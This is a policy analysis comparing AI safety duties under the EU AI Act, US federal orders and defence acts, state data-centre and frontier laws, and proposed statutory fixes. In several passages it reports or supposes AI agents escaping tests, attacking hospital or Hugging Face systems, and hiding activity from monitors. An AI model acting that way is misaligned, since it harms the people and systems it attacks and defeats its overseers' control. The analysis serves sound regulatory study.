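The argument depends on the AI Act covering the models that the new law would support, and the Act does cover commercial frontier models sold in Europe.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that a model is presumed to join at 10^25 operations of training computation. It requires them to do four things:

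- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

All four duties fall on the company that develops the model, and all four concern safety. The cybersecurity duty qualifies because it helps protect a dangerous model's weights. It also covers the building where the servers stand, so the two laws can't be separated into one about models and one about buildings. A developer that rents its servers is still responsible for protecting that building, and has to get that protection from the operator by contract.

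Article 55 names no benchmark and no result that would count as a failure, and words such as "adequate" leave room for argument. It also sets no date for the evaluation, although a recital says providers should evaluate a model particularly before they first release it. The act is clearer about the penalty. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with a maximum of about $20,000 under South Korea's act.

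The reporting duty also covers only serious incidents, which the AI Act defines by their results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that tries to copy itself to another server and fails has caused none of these. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared the EU and Californian incident rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

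### The code of practice

A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model.

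The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory should send its first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of the model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. But refusing doesn't remove the duties in Article 55. A company outside the code has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which may involve more questions and paperwork. A company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company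 gets a formal presumption that it complies only by following harmonised European standards.

The code is therefore soft law, but unlike Japan's guidelines, it is backed by a binding duty. This arrangement also addresses the concern that statutes quickly become outdated, because experts can revise the tests in the code without changing Article 55.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission supervises compliance with these duties through the AI Office and has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

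The AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by alerting the office to a risk.

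If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses access or ignores such a request can face the same fines as one that breaks Article 55. The UK's AI Security Institute has none of these powers.

However, a provider doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model, and under the code it generally has to submit its report only by the time the model goes on the market. Officials may therefore first read an alarming report when the public already has access to the model. They can then restrict a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but they can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

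### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was meant to simplify the Act's rules. The main change was a delay for high-risk systems, the category for sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. Most of the rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

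The omnibus also banned AI that produces sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. It gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, so that one authority can examine both the system and the model.

The four duties in Article 55 stayed in place. The 2026 delay mostly helps companies that build or use high-risk products, while the frontier rules took effect on schedule. This weakens Leicht's argument that the EU's repeated delays show how hard it is to regulate frontier developers. Leicht may still be right that pressure from Washington would make the Commission hesitate to withdraw an American company's model. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, and there is little evidence on this so far.

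### What a data-centre operator owes

The AI Act has no duties specifically for data centres, according to Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (2025). An operator has duties only for the AI systems it provides or uses. The most relevant systems are the high-risk ones used as safety components of critical digital infrastructure, such as AI that monitors fire alarms or water pressure. An operator that builds such a system must manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. An operator that only uses one must follow the instructions, monitor the system and store its logs. AI that only detects cyberattacks or saves electricity doesn't count as high-risk.

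The omnibus moved the start of these duties to December 2027. Until then, the AI Act requires very little of an operator, even for AI that helps protect the building from fire.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's network security directive, NIS2, requires data centres and cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The British bill would impose similar requirements.

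Osborne Clarke expects the AI Act to influence operators indirectly, because customers with duties under it will want contracts that help them comply. For example, an operator may agree to keep certain records or to stop a system quickly in an emergency. These promises are useful, but their content depends on what the customer asks for.

### Internal use, research and defence

The division of labour between the two laws works least well for models that the AI Act excludes or may exclude. The act's duties on general-purpose models fall on providers, which it defines as companies that place their models on the market. A recital exempts some models that companies use only internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could argue that Article 55 covers a frontier model used only to help its developer's engineers design the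 next one. The developer could reply that it has not placed the model on the market, and that a recital can guide how courts interpret the articles but can't override them. Such a model may be more capable than any on the market, and its users may give it wide access to the company's computers.

The act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells its research model to the public, or a general-purpose model has both military and civilian users, the exclusion no longer covers everything the company does with the model.

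The proposed law would support work in both excluded areas, scientific research and defence. The European Commission lists scientific discovery first among the possible uses of the frontier models it wants to fund, and a recital calls for highly secure computing facilities to train defence-related models. A consortium could therefore receive public computing time for a frontier model reserved for scientists, and rely on the research exclusion to avoid the duties in Article 55. If that worked, the memorandum's claim that the AI Act covers safety would be wrong for that model.

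The exclusions exist because researchers need to experiment without preparing a compliance file for every prototype, and because national security remains the responsibility of member states. These are stronger reasons against regulating every laboratory than against attaching conditions to scarce EU computing time, which projects are free not to apply for. The Commission proposes three criteria for recognising frontier projects and could have added a fourth on testing.

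### One model from construction to accident

Suppose the proposal passes unchanged, and a company rents a strategic data centre in an acceleration zone to train a frontier model that it plans to sell. The main duties would be as follows:

| Stage | Company training the model | Data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | None under either law | Permits and any sustainability rules for the zone, under the proposal |
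| Training | Notify the Commission under the AI Act that the model has reached the compute threshold, or will | Manage cybersecurity risks under NIS2; keep contractual promises to the company |
| Release | All of Article 55, plus the AI Act's documentation and copyright rules | The same as during training |
| After an incident | Report to the AI Office under the AI Act | Report under NIS2 if its own service is significantly affected |

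How the Act applies is least clear during training. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which could be before training ends. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run. Yet Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that has signed the code will probably start its assessments during training anyway, but it is less certain that the Commission could fine one that waited until just before release.

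The rules are much clearer after release. If an attacker used the model to shut down a hospital network, the company would have to report the incident once it learned that its model was involved. It would have two days to do so if it had signed the code and the disruption was serious enough. The AI Office could ask for documents, test the model and require the company to restrict it. The data centre's operator would have nothing to report if its servers had worked normally, and the data centre would keep its strategic status.

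The outcome might be different if the company had never released the model. Suppose an agent escaped from an internal test and shut down the same hospital network. Schwab and colleagues note that agents have already acted against real systems during capability tests. The company could argue that Article 2 excludes testing before release. The Commission could reply that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the AI Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission could also cite the recital on models with systemic risk, but the company would answer that Article 2 prevails over a recital. Hospital managers would have to report the attack under NIS2, but they might not know that an AI agent was behind it. Even if the company knew, it might have no clear duty under the AI Act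 to tell anyone.

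## United States: federal AI measures and state data-centre laws

Several of the companies that must comply with Article 55 of the EU's AI Act are American, but US federal law has no equivalent. *Comprehensive Schemes*, WashU Law's guide to AI regulation, describes the United States as having no comprehensive federal scheme and state rules that mostly deal with particular subjects. For six months in 2025, though, federal data-centre policy included a plan for the government to help evaluate models that companies trained on public land.

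### Two executive orders on data centres

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. An executive order instructs federal agencies and binds companies only indirectly, for example through a contract. This order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their land where companies could build frontier AI data centres. Companies would compete for the sites, and the winners would sign leases with ten sets of conditions.

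President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on 23 July 2025. Its text, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revokes the Biden order in one sentence and concentrates on getting data centres built faster. The main clauses compare as follows:

| Subject | Biden order (14141) | Trump order (14318) |
|---|---|---|
| Which data centres | Those able to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art | Those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI |
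| Power | New clean generation to match the site's use hour by hour | Faster permits, including for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Costs | The companies pay, including market value for the land | Possible loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Security | Cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that cover model weights | No condition on weights; leases on military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations" |
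| Model evaluation | A memorandum with the AI Safety Institute to support evaluations of models at the site | None |
| National-security assessment | Regular joint assessments of models developed on the site | None |
| Investors | Report them, and limit the role of any the government objects to | None |

The Trump order contains none of the Biden order's conditions on models. It does mention national security, for example as a reason a project can qualify for support, but no clause deals with what a model can do. An agency could still negotiate security terms for a particular lease, since the order doesn't forbid them.

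The revocation is weak evidence that the Trump administration objected to model evaluation in particular, because it also removed the conditions on clean power, American-made chips and computing time for start-ups.

### What the evaluation condition would have required

The Biden order's evaluation condition only partly meets the duty test. It required companies owning or operating frontier data centres on the leased sites to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, an evaluation body within NIST. The memorandum was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess national-security and other significant risks. The condition covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site.

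But the order set no date for an evaluation and no result that would count as a failure. It also set no penalty, so any penalty would have had to come from the lease. The departments had to include the condition only as far as they considered it consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest, so they could weaken it.

The condition might also have missed the most important company, the one training the model. The order allowed one company to own a data centre and another to operate it, and either might rent servers to a third that trained the model. An operator can't give the government access to a customer's model unless the customer agrees. The operator could have required that agreement in its contracts, but the order didn't explicitly require the customer to sign anything. A developer could also avoid the scheme by training on private land.

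Even so, the order helps answer the European Commission's case for keeping model safety out of its data-centre proposal. The AI Safety Institute would have helped test the models, so officials who approve buildings wouldn't have had to judge them. A government that offers companies scarce land or computing time can ask for a model evaluation in return.

The institute also had to evaluate the security implications of publicly available models that it considered globally significant, whether or not companies had trained them at the leased sites. This duty bound the government but gave the institute no power over developers.

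The departments were due to have their lease frameworks ready by 30 June 2025. Trump revoked the order 23 days after that deadline, so the conditions had little time to affect anyone.

### Testing returns on a voluntary basis

The federal government resumed testing models in 2026 without tying the tests to the use of federal land. On 5 May it announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, does the testing.

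An executive order followed on 2 June. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces it to alarm over Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic had limited in April because it could find and exploit software weaknesses. The order creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and directs officials to develop classified benchmarks for models, according to the AGORA policy archive's entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). But it doesn't require companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes. A clause in the order's testing section also says the section can't be read as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing". EY reports that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and industry raised concerns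 about innovation.

These arrangements may reach more frontier models than the Biden order would have, because they don't depend on where a company trains. But like the UK's, they depend on developers' continued cooperation. The administration continued in this direction on 29 September, when it announced another order and an industry accord on "super intelligence", and the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

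### Artificial general intelligence in the defence acts

Congress has written artificial general intelligence (AGI) into law, but only as a subject for the Pentagon to study. The provision is in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the latest version of the annual law that sets US military policy. Legislators often add proposals that might fail alone to this bill because Congress treats it as one it must pass.

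AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces a provision that required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study what adversaries might do with it, write a policy for the department's use of systems more advanced than any that exist, and plan for keeping people able to override AI. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and it ends on 31 December 2027.

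On the duty test, section 1535 sets a clear deadline and names the officials responsible, but it provides no consequence if they fail. More importantly, it places no duty on developers. A company that believed it was close to building AGI would not have to tell the committee or test the system. This fits the pattern Hung and colleagues found across 684 federal documents, which are more specific about the government's own AI than about the industry's.

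The act doesn't define AGI, though a separate Senate bill for the same committee, republished by Bill Sponsor, did. According to the legal publication Lawfare, AGI is commonly understood as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. The omission does little harm in a law that orders a study, because the members can agree on a meaning as they work, but it would be a serious flaw in a law that imposed a duty on developers, since any company could deny that its system was AGI.

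The committee may not achieve much, even as a study. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They found no public sign by 30 June that the department had set it up, although the law didn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the department's plans. Basumallik and colleagues think such attention from Congress could determine whether the committee does serious work or is a formality.

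Two other sections of the act deal with AI systems that the department already uses or buys:

- Section 1533 requires a common way of assessing the department's AI models, including standards for performance and testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major systems by January 2028.
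- Section 1513 requires a security framework against threats such as insiders, poisoned training data and tampering. The department must then extend its practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

The assessments in section 1533 may not cover some important systems. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A planning tool for twenty senior commanders could matter far more than an email assistant for thousands of clerks, but only the assistant would clearly need an assessment.

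Section 1513 comes closest to a safety duty on companies, because its security practices could help protect model weights. But AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) classifies it as applying mainly to the government, and its effect on a developer depends on contract rules that the department has to write. A company that does no defence work can ignore it. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and Secretary Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 suggests that the department will favour speed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the memo argues that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

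The next defence bill may add incident reporting, though again inside the department. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text in December 2026, but the bill is not yet law.

### What state AI and data-centre laws regulate

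Federal law contains little on AI, so most American AI legislation comes from the states. In 2025, state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150 laws, on very different subjects. In the areas where Curl and Rozenshtein find legislators most active, more than half of the states restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require disclaimers on it, and nearly all ban sexual deepfakes made without consent. Illinois bans discriminatory AI in hiring, and Tennessee has extended performers' publicity rights to AI imitations of their voices.

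These laws deal with real injuries, and a person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may care much more about them than about frontier models. But they apply to particular uses of AI and, apart from a few frontier-model laws such as California's and New York's, don't require developers to find out what their models can do.

State data-centre laws have even less to do with model safety. They mainly deal with electricity, water, tax and where companies may build. Texas and Minnesota passed substantial ones in 2025.

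The Texas law, Senate Bill 6, protects the power grid from very large customers, generally those that need at least 75 megawatts. A company applying for a connection must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether it has made similar requests elsewhere in the state, so that planners don't count the same data centre twice. Large sites that connect after 2025 must also be ready to lose power in a grid emergency. The law therefore provides a way to switch off the servers because electricity is short, but not because a model running on them is attacking, for example, a hospital's computers.

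Minnesota's law extends a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment to 35 years, but it ends the exemption for electricity and charges the largest sites an annual fee of between $2 million and $5 million. A company planning to use more than 100 million gallons of water a year must go through an early review with the state's natural resources department. West Virginia, by contrast, barred local governments from applying their zoning and noise rules to certain large data centres.

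Some of these duties would do very well on the duty test if they concerned a safety property. The Texas rules define the customers they cover by a number of megawatts and require a specific payment before a study begins. Legislators can evidently write complete duties, and they have written them for the parts of the industry that neighbours and electricity customers can see.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

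Montana's 2025 act responds to the opposite concern, that governments will restrict computing too much. It protects people's ability to own and use computational resources for lawful purposes. Government restrictions on that ability must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, a standard close to the one American courts use for laws that limit fundamental rights.

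The act also has one clause on risk management, for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Suppose a Montana water utility lets an AI system decide how much chlorine to add to the supply. The duty test gives these answers:

| Question | Montana's risk-management clause |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The deployer, here the utility |
| What triggers the duty? | An AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility wholly or partly |
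| What must they do, and to what standard? | Develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework, an international standard or another recognised framework |
| By when? | After deploying the system, with no fixed deadline |
| What follows if they do not? | No penalty in the act |

This is a safety duty because a mistake with the chlorine could poison people, and it is clear who must act and when the duty applies. The standard is weaker than it looks because the utility only has to consider a framework, not follow it, and NIST's would let it choose its own metrics. A plan written to satisfy federal requirements also counts as compliance.

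The clause lets the utility switch the system on first and write the policy later. This timing is harder to defend, because a policy is most useful before the system starts running, when the utility can still test it on past data or decide not to use it. The clause doesn't require the utility to send the policy to anyone, or to have a way to turn the AI off and return control to a person. If people fell ill, a court might ask whether the policy was reasonable, which gives a careful utility some reason to write a good one. The company that developed the AI has no duty under the clause.

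The act's main provision could also make later safety rules harder to write. A city or state agency that wanted to restrict a dangerous use of computing would have to show that no milder measure would work. The act's examples of compelling interests include deepfakes and nuisances from data-centre buildings, but not dangerous model capabilities. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could also accept preventing a biological attack. The legislature could also override the act with a later statute. The provision therefore mostly affects agencies and local governments, which would need evidence about models that nobody in Montana is required to collect.

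### The December 2025 order and federal pre-emption

Other states could lose the power to regulate AI developers. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a version of President Trump's budget bill that would have banned state AI regulation for ten years, but Congress dropped the ban before enacting the bill. Later that year, an attempt to include a ban in the defence bill also failed.

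Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). According to WashU Law, the order required the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider limiting other grants to states that agreed not to enforce those laws.

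The order also instructed officials to recommend a federal law that would displace conflicting state laws. The recommendation had to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and states' own purchasing and use of AI. Texas could therefore keep its rules on connecting data centres to the grid, but states might lose the power to require developers to test models, because no exemption covered such rules. A reasonable explanation for the difference is that power lines and water supplies are local and a model's capabilities are not.

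An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, as Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has repeatedly argued (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC also opposed a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in July 2026, which would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

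The December order asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that make models alter their output. Even if courts accept that the ban displaces other state laws, the theory seems poorly suited to safety duties. A company may face a real conflict if a state requires an answer that the FTC considers deceptive. But a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, or report that the model has broken into a computer, without changing any of its answers.

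Pressure can change state law without a court victory. Colorado rewrote its AI act in May 2026 while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast describes the replacement as based on notices, and EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. The original act was mainly about discrimination, so the change hurts job and loan applicants more than it hurts frontier safety. Legislators in other states considering duties for developers will still have noticed it.

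By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had displaced state AI laws. The White House had asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and the sponsors of the leading bill are rewriting it to protect stricter state rules. Until Congress acts, state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or a state gives way.

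### The argument for uniform rules

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that a developer sells the same model in every state and shouldn't have to comply with fifty sets of state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, want uniform rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for this reason. A large state can also in effect legislate for the rest of the country. If California made developers change how they train their models, people in Ohio would get the changed models without having voted for anyone who wrote the rule.

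The federal government also has better information than the states about some risks. It can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which a state attorney general usually can't do. Supporters of light rules also argue, as some do in the UK, that voluntary testing should come before a statutory standard.

The case for a single national rule is strong for technical standards and fairly weak for reporting. If one state requires an incident report within 72 hours and another allows 15 days, a developer can send both the same report within 72 hours. Incompatible safety tests in two states would cause much more trouble, especially if a model had to behave differently to pass each one.

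Uniform rules for frontier models would help small firms little, because small firms don't train those models. The FRONTIER Act would leave state rules for deployers and users in place, so small firms would still face most of the differing state rules that apply to them now.

Opponents reply that displacing state law without creating a federal safety duty leaves no duty at all. They are right as far as frontier developers' obligations are concerned. The ten-year ban would have stopped states from requiring safety tests or incident reports without creating federal requirements to replace them. No American authority could have fined a developer for skipping a test, though voluntary testing would have continued for as long as companies agreed to it, and victims could still have sued under any general law the ban left in place.

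Federal preemption of state AI laws would remove few safety duties, because most of the almost 150 state laws enacted in 2025 impose none. The duties lost would be those in the few frontier laws, which are also the laws developers are most likely to want made uniform. A federal law that copied the main requirements of these frontier laws could replace them without reducing protection, and could extend that protection to states that have none.

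States' power to regulate AI therefore depends largely on how Congress words any law that overrides theirs. An earlier House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the three areas it covers, so a state couldn't shorten the federal deadline for reporting an incident even if it turned out to be too long.

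In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. This would address most of the opponents' objection but bring back some of the patchwork of state laws. It can also be hard to tell which law is stricter. For example, a state might require reports within a day but only after a death, while federal law allowed two weeks but also covered near misses. Someone would have to judge which rule was more protective overall or compare the two piece by piece.

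A federal duty would also need to be in a statute before it could safely replace state laws. The Biden order's evaluation condition lasted 190 days before a new president ended it without a vote in Congress.

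## Ways to add safety duties to laws that lack them

Most governments already have a vague clause, a testing institute without powers, or a data-centre scheme with conditions on water and electricity. They could add a safety duty to any of these with less effort than a general AI statute takes. But these changes would not cover some developers, and only new legislation would bind them.

### Completing an existing clause

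The invented clause "providers shall ensure that AI systems are safe and trustworthy" gives one partial answer to the duty test's five questions. A version that answers all of them might read:

> 1. A company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 operations must test whether the model can substantially help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, attack the computers of an essential service, or evade its operators' control.
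> 2. The company must use the test methods that the Safety Authority publishes or, until there are any, the best methods available. Before testing, it must tell the Authority what result would stop it from using or releasing the model.
> 3. The company must send the Authority the results at least 30 days before it releases the model or puts it into general use among its own staff, and again before any update that makes the model substantially more capable.
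> 4. A company that learns that its model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, including during a test, must tell the Authority within 72 hours.
> 5. The Authority may fine a company that breaches this section up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and may forbid the model's use or release until the company complies.

The threshold and the fine come from the EU's AI Act, but the redraft is stricter than the Act because it plainly covers models that a company uses only internally and has no exception for accidents during testing. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The redraft also lets officials fine a company for the violation itself, whereas South Korean officials have to issue an order first and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

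The main burden on developers is the 30-day wait, which is long when a rival may release a better model next month. The Authority would need staff who can interpret the results.

The clause's obvious weakness is that it lets the company choose its own pass mark. A developer could declare that it would withhold a model only if the model could build a weapon unaided, and then pass every time. But it would have to declare this to the Authority in advance, and an Authority with five such declarations could see which company had chosen the easiest pass mark. It could then publish a stricter method. Legislators would probably write worse pass marks today, since nobody yet knows where most of them should be set.

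The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, similarly completed a rule after it took effect. Its Regulation 10 has applied since 1 September 2023 to AI and other autonomous systems that process personal data, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). A system in commercial use for high-risk processing must have a certificate, and the firm must appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer, as Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* explains. The centre added the accreditation and certification framework later, Pinsent Masons notes. Until then, no firm could obtain the certificate, so the rule in effect prohibited commercial use of these systems for high-risk processing.

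By August 2026 the regulation was in full enforcement, with fines starting at $25,000 per violation, according to Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026). The centre has also proposed a Regulation 11 on accreditation and certification. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy Proposed Changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026) summarises the consultation, which closed on 18 July. The amendments were still moving towards enactment in August.

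Forbidding an activity until a certificate exists, as Dubai did, gives companies a strong reason to press officials to finish the certification scheme, because they lose from delay. Companies usually gain from delay when a statute leaves its details to later rules, as providers in Vietnam did while they had no list of high-risk systems. But a government that was slow to write the scheme would hold back useful products, so Dubai's approach suits a narrow class of systems better than AI in general.

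Regulation 10 addresses personal data, not safety from serious harm. A certified system might handle its users' records perfectly and still help a user write malicious code. Enforcement is also too recent to show whether certification has changed how firms behave.

### Giving evaluation bodies powers

Many governments already employ people who can test models. Schwab and colleagues observe that the states in their sample, where they deal with models directly, "build capacity to observe" them and impose few duties on developers. The UK institute, for instance, can test a model only if its developer agrees. A short amendment could give such a body the right to access models, the power to require changes, or the right to refer cases to a regulator that must respond.

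Access matters most, because the other two are of little use without it. A statute could require developers to give testers a model within 14 days of a request, including a version without its usual refusals, so that testers can also see capabilities that the refusals would hide.

Access alone may still achieve little. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a proposed US framework under which CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. It points out that CAISI could not block a model and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to evaluate models on time.

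Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and one team needs four weeks to evaluate a model. A body with one team could evaluate only 13 of the 20 models in a year. The other seven would go on sale untested, and developers could improve their chances of avoiding evaluation by all releasing in the same month. The remedy is either more teams or a rule that lets the body pause the review deadline when it finds something worrying.

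The power to refer a case to a regulator costs less and is easier to defend. American aviation has used this approach for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order an airline to do anything. It sends recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which by law must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An AI evaluation body with the same power could send a regulator its finding that a model hides its activity from the people monitoring it, and the regulator would have to explain any decision not to act.

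Developers may object that they share more with scientists than with inspectors, so an institute with enforcement powers would learn less. This is a serious objection to letting one body both run the tests and impose the fines, but a weaker objection to referral, where the testers pass cases to another body that decides on penalties. The objection also assumes that developers will keep sharing information voluntarily.

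How a law words the power to block an AI model matters as much as whether it grants that power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

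Much in that draft depends on the word "imminent." A model that teaches someone to make a pathogen might lead to deaths a year later, after months of laboratory work, and a developer's lawyers could argue that no harm was imminent on the day of release. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

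There is almost no evidence on how such powers work in practice. The EU's AI Office has them but has only been able to use them since August 2026.

### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have legislated specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. The two compare as follows:

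| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same |
| Safety plan | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Publish a plan, and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred |
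| Independent audits | Not required; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act covers large developers and adds reporting requirements for risks from their models. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports the signing and describes the act as modelled on the other two laws and part of a push to build a national framework from the states up. The main addition is a yearly audit of frontier developers' safety practices by an independent third party, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

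All three are among the very few safety duties on companies that train models. California's meets every part of the duty test, but the developer mostly sets the standard itself. It writes a safety plan, and the state can penalise it for breaking the plan or making false statements about it. A developer that commits to little in its plan therefore has few commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

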